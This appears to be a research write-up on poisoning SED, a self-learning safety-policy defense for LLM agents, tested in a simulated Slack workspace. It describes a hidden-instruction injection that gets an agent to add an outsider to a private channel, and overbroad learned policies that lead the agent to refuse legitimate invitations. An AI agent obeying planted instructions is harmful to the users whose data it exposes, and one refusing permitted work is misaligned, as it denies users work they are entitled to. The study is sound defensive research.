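Noor and Jiang tested an agent in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where ordinary tasks include inviting people and adding them to channels. The agent ran on a Nemotron model, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged the sessions and wrote the policies.

The attack begins when the agent, while doing another task, reads content with a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent follows the instruction, and the judge correctly labels the session harmful. A suitable policy would forbid the agent from changing a channel's membership in response to content it has read. SED can instead write a policy that treats any membership change as unsafe.

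The table shows how the two policies would affect later requests. The requests are illustrative.

| Later request | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to add an outsider to a channel | Ignore | Ignore |
| A user asks the agent to add a colleague | Carry out | Refuse |
| A user asks the agent to invite a contractor | Carry out | Refuse |
| A user asks for a summary of a channel | Carry out | Carry out |

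Both policies stop the original attack, so a test that only repeats the attack can't tell them apart.

The attacker doesn't need access to SED's memory, because SED writes and stores the policy itself. But SED learns only after the agent has carried out the harmful action, so the outsider has already entered the private channel, and the refusals add to that harm.

Noor and Jiang ran the experiment ten times with the membership attack in SED's memory and ten times without it. Both memories also contained one ordinary injection, so the comparison isolates the effect of the membership attack. Noor and Jiang stopped SED from learning during the test.

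| Measure | Clean SED | Poisoned SED |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership and invitation tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one legitimate task refused | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The original injection also failed in all 60 attempts against the poisoned version, but succeeded in all six against an agent without SED. A security team that monitored only blocked attacks and unrelated work would therefore see nothing wrong.

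The damage was probably so concentrated partly because SED retrieves policies that resemble the user's request. A policy about adding people is most likely to reach the agent when someone asks it to add people. SED is less likely to retrieve that policy for a request to summarise a channel, where it wouldn't apply anyway.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second set of ten runs, the poisoned agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36% in the first set. The five tasks in each run also share one memory, so the 50 results in a set contain less information than 50 independent trials would. The direction of the effect is much clearer, because the agent refused at least one legitimate task in every poisoned run of both sets.

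Further attacks of the same kind didn't broaden the policy any further than the first had. When Noor and Jiang let SED continue through harmless sessions, the success rate on legitimate tasks recovered to about 60–65%. But SED kept the policy, and requests to add several people at once were still affected.

A data agent could be affected in the same way. If SED responded to the leak of customer contacts with a policy against emailing customer data, a salesperson could no longer have the agent email a customer's address to a delivery firm. This is an extrapolation, because Noor and Jiang tested only one defence and mainly one family of tasks, and none of the tasks involved a database.

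### Models that resist the injection

If the agent ignores the hidden instruction, no harmful session occurs, so SED has nothing to learn from. The attack therefore depends on which model runs the agent. In a test with eight attempts in Slack and eight in a banking workspace, Nemotron followed 15 of 16 injections and gpt-oss-120b followed 13. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 followed none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, tested separately on 16 banking injections, also followed none.

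Sixteen failed attempts offer limited reassurance because a single success is enough to poison the memory. A model that followed such injections 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of resisting all 16. Resistance to these injections also doesn't imply resistance to others. In the customer-records tests by Le and colleagues, planted instructions worked on an undefended agent running Kimi K3 41% of the time. It is unknown whether those attacks would also lead SED to write broad policies.

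Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, and all five of their attempts failed:

- They tried to get an attacker's instructions copied into a policy. The model that writes policies described the attack as something to prevent and didn't copy the instructions.
- They filled the memory with other entries to keep a useful policy from being retrieved. SED ranks policies by relevance, so the useful one stayed near the top.
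- They added related policies in the hope that SED would combine them into an unsafe general one. SED kept or strengthened the protection.
- They planted false records claiming that a harmful action had taken place. The judge wasn't fooled in any of ten cases, apparently because it relied on what the agent had actually done.
- They divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

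These results suggest that SED, like Membrane, is harder to make permissive than restrictive. But they are based on only ten forged records and three divided actions.

An agent can also do harm if it learns too broad a lesson. Noor and Jiang cite SkillPoison, an attack on agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. The attack removes the conditions under which a procedure was appropriate, so the agent later uses it where it causes harm. SED avoids this risk by learning only from sessions it classifies as harmful, but it therefore has no examples of what to allow.

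### Self-poisoning

SED can learn an overly broad policy even when nobody attacks it. The judge sometimes labels a harmless session harmful, and SED then writes a policy that blocks legitimate work. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning. Their judge mislabelled sessions that involved adding an internal colleague, making a legitimate update to a field, or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it.

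They didn't measure how often this happens. In their main experiment, the clean version of SED still completed all 50 legitimate tasks, so self-poisoning doesn't explain the failures of the poisoned version. The mislabelled sessions came from separate tests of harmless requests that looked sensitive.

Le and colleagues had already found a similar problem. They let SED learn from harmful tasks in AgentHarm, then gave it harmless ones. The agent scored 64.7% on the harmless tasks when they froze SED's memory first, and 63.1% when SED kept learning. Some of these tasks reached a legitimate goal through steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled those sessions harmful, and the new policies blocked similar ones. The 1.6-point difference is small, but it came from a single benchmark, and a company would run SED for much longer.

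Because real attacks are rare, the judge's mistakes could soon outnumber them. If one session in 1,000 is harmful and the judge mislabels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, about nine in ten of the sessions SED learns from would be legitimate.

These decisions may be especially hard for a data agent's judge. If a finance director asks for a summary of the salary table, the trace shows the agent reading confidential data and repeating it. Whether that is harmful depends on the director's permissions, which the trace may not include.

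A wrongly refused request also does not become an example of what to allow, because SED stores neither refusals nor harmless sessions. Someone would have to notice the refusals and correct the policy.

### Two ways to narrow a policy

Noor and Jiang tested two repairs. Both act when SED writes a policy, so they add no delay to the agent's later work.

The simpler repair borrows Membrane's idea of contrast by giving the model that writes the policy a legitimate session along with the harmful one. For example, a legitimate session in which a user asks for a colleague to be added to a channel could lead the model to base the policy on who made the request instead of on the action. Someone has to choose a suitable example by hand.

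The other repair is a broadness check, which tests each proposed policy before SED stores it:

1. A language model generates eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action. For membership changes, they cover adding one person, adding several, inviting a colleague and inviting an outsider.
2. Software checks whether the policy restricts such actions without considering who asked for them. A language model also checks whether the policy would block any of the eight requests.
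3. If either check finds a problem, the policy goes back for rewriting, at most twice.
4. SED accepts the rewritten policy if it still detects the original attack and no longer looks too broad.

If both rewrites fail, SED records the case and keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack. The check therefore allows some over-refusal to keep protection against a known attack.

SED's results vary between sets of runs, so Noor and Jiang measured the repairs against a new baseline of 52%. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks each agent completed.

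| Version of SED | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 100% |

Neither repair let the original injection through in any of the 60 attempts on each model. Both reduced over-refusal considerably, but the results don't establish which is better. On Nemotron, the agent completed three more of the 50 runs with the broadness check than with the matched example, and the difference comes entirely from requests to add several people at once. The agent completed that task in eight of ten runs with the broadness check and three of ten with the matched example. On the other four tasks, the published totals imply that it did slightly better with the matched example, completing 38 of 40 runs compared with 36.

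The order reversed on gpt-oss-120b, but that model's scores cover only the two tasks it completed reliably with clean memory. Noor and Jiang suggest that the broadness check may produce more precise policies that some agents have trouble applying, though they didn't test this explanation.

Some evidence suggests that applying a policy is a separate problem from writing it. In several of the remaining failures, the policy already contained the right exception, but the agent refused a legitimate request because it closely resembled the attack. Checking the policy's wording can't detect this. A more direct test would be to give the agent the new policy, run some legitimate tasks and count the refusals before SED stores the policy. This would resemble VEPA's replay of past decisions, but SED would have to start keeping harmless sessions.

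The broadness check narrowed nine of the ten policies that were too broad. SED proposed 25 policies across the ten Nemotron runs, and the other 15 already distinguished users' own requests from instructions found elsewhere. However, the researchers designed the check around membership changes, the same kind of task they used to evaluate it. A company with a data agent would need equivalent tests for exports, lookups and reports, and the check might still miss a kind of legitimate request that nobody had thought of.

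### Removing a bad policy

An administrator who notices the refusals can delete the policy responsible, but part of its effect may remain. When SED groups related policies, it can write a general policy based on all of them, and the bad policy may have influenced that one. This follows from SED's published design, but the experiments on poisoned memory didn't test it. The administrator would also have to check the general policy, or rebuild the tree without the bad policy.

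The same problem affects other agents that learn from experience. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) find little evidence on how to repair everything that later developed from a bad lesson. They point out that one success proves that an attack works, but proving that a system has recovered is harder because the lesson could take effect again wherever the system has reused it.

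### Sharing policies between organisations

A company could protect itself sooner by using policies that others have learned from attacks, but it would also import their mistakes. If one company shared the broad policy on membership changes, agents at companies that had never been attacked could start refusing legitimate requests.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, consider this risk for a defence that writes new detection rules and can share them, along with samples of attacks, through a central library. An attacker could pose as an ordinary participant and submit invented samples or altered rules. These could make other companies' defences block harmless content or miss real attacks. CAITLYN has several safeguards:

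- Sharing is off unless a company chooses to turn it on.
- Contributions must pass tests by software and a separate automated review.
- Security experts examine every contribution before other companies receive it.
- No rule from outside takes effect automatically.

The software tests may not be strict enough on their own. When CAITLYN writes a rule itself, the rule must match every attack sample and flag no more than one of five harmless samples. A rule that flags 30% of harmless content would pass the harmless part of that test about half the time. In one of the researchers' experiments, 24 rules were accepted, but a later filter removed 20 of them. If contributed rules face the same five-sample test, the defence relies heavily on that filter and on the experts to reject bad rules.

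False samples could also undermine the test. If an attacker submits an ordinary supplier's invoice as an example of an attack, a rule has to flag that invoice to pass the test. The harmless samples would reveal the problem only if they included something similar. An expert could recognise the invoice as harmless, but might have more trouble with a sample that mixes a real attack with wording common in legitimate invoices.

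Liang and colleagues didn't test these safeguards with a full poisoning attempt. They acknowledge that a plausible contribution could still get past an expert, and that someone who takes over an operator's account could bypass the whole process.

The policy in Noor and Jiang's experiment could be particularly hard for an expert to reject because it came from a real attack, it stops that attack, and an honest company could have submitted it. The expert would also have to consider which legitimate requests it blocks, and those differ between companies. For example, a bank may rarely invite outsiders to its channels, while an advertising agency may do so every day. Each company could try a shared policy on its own harmless sessions before turning it on.
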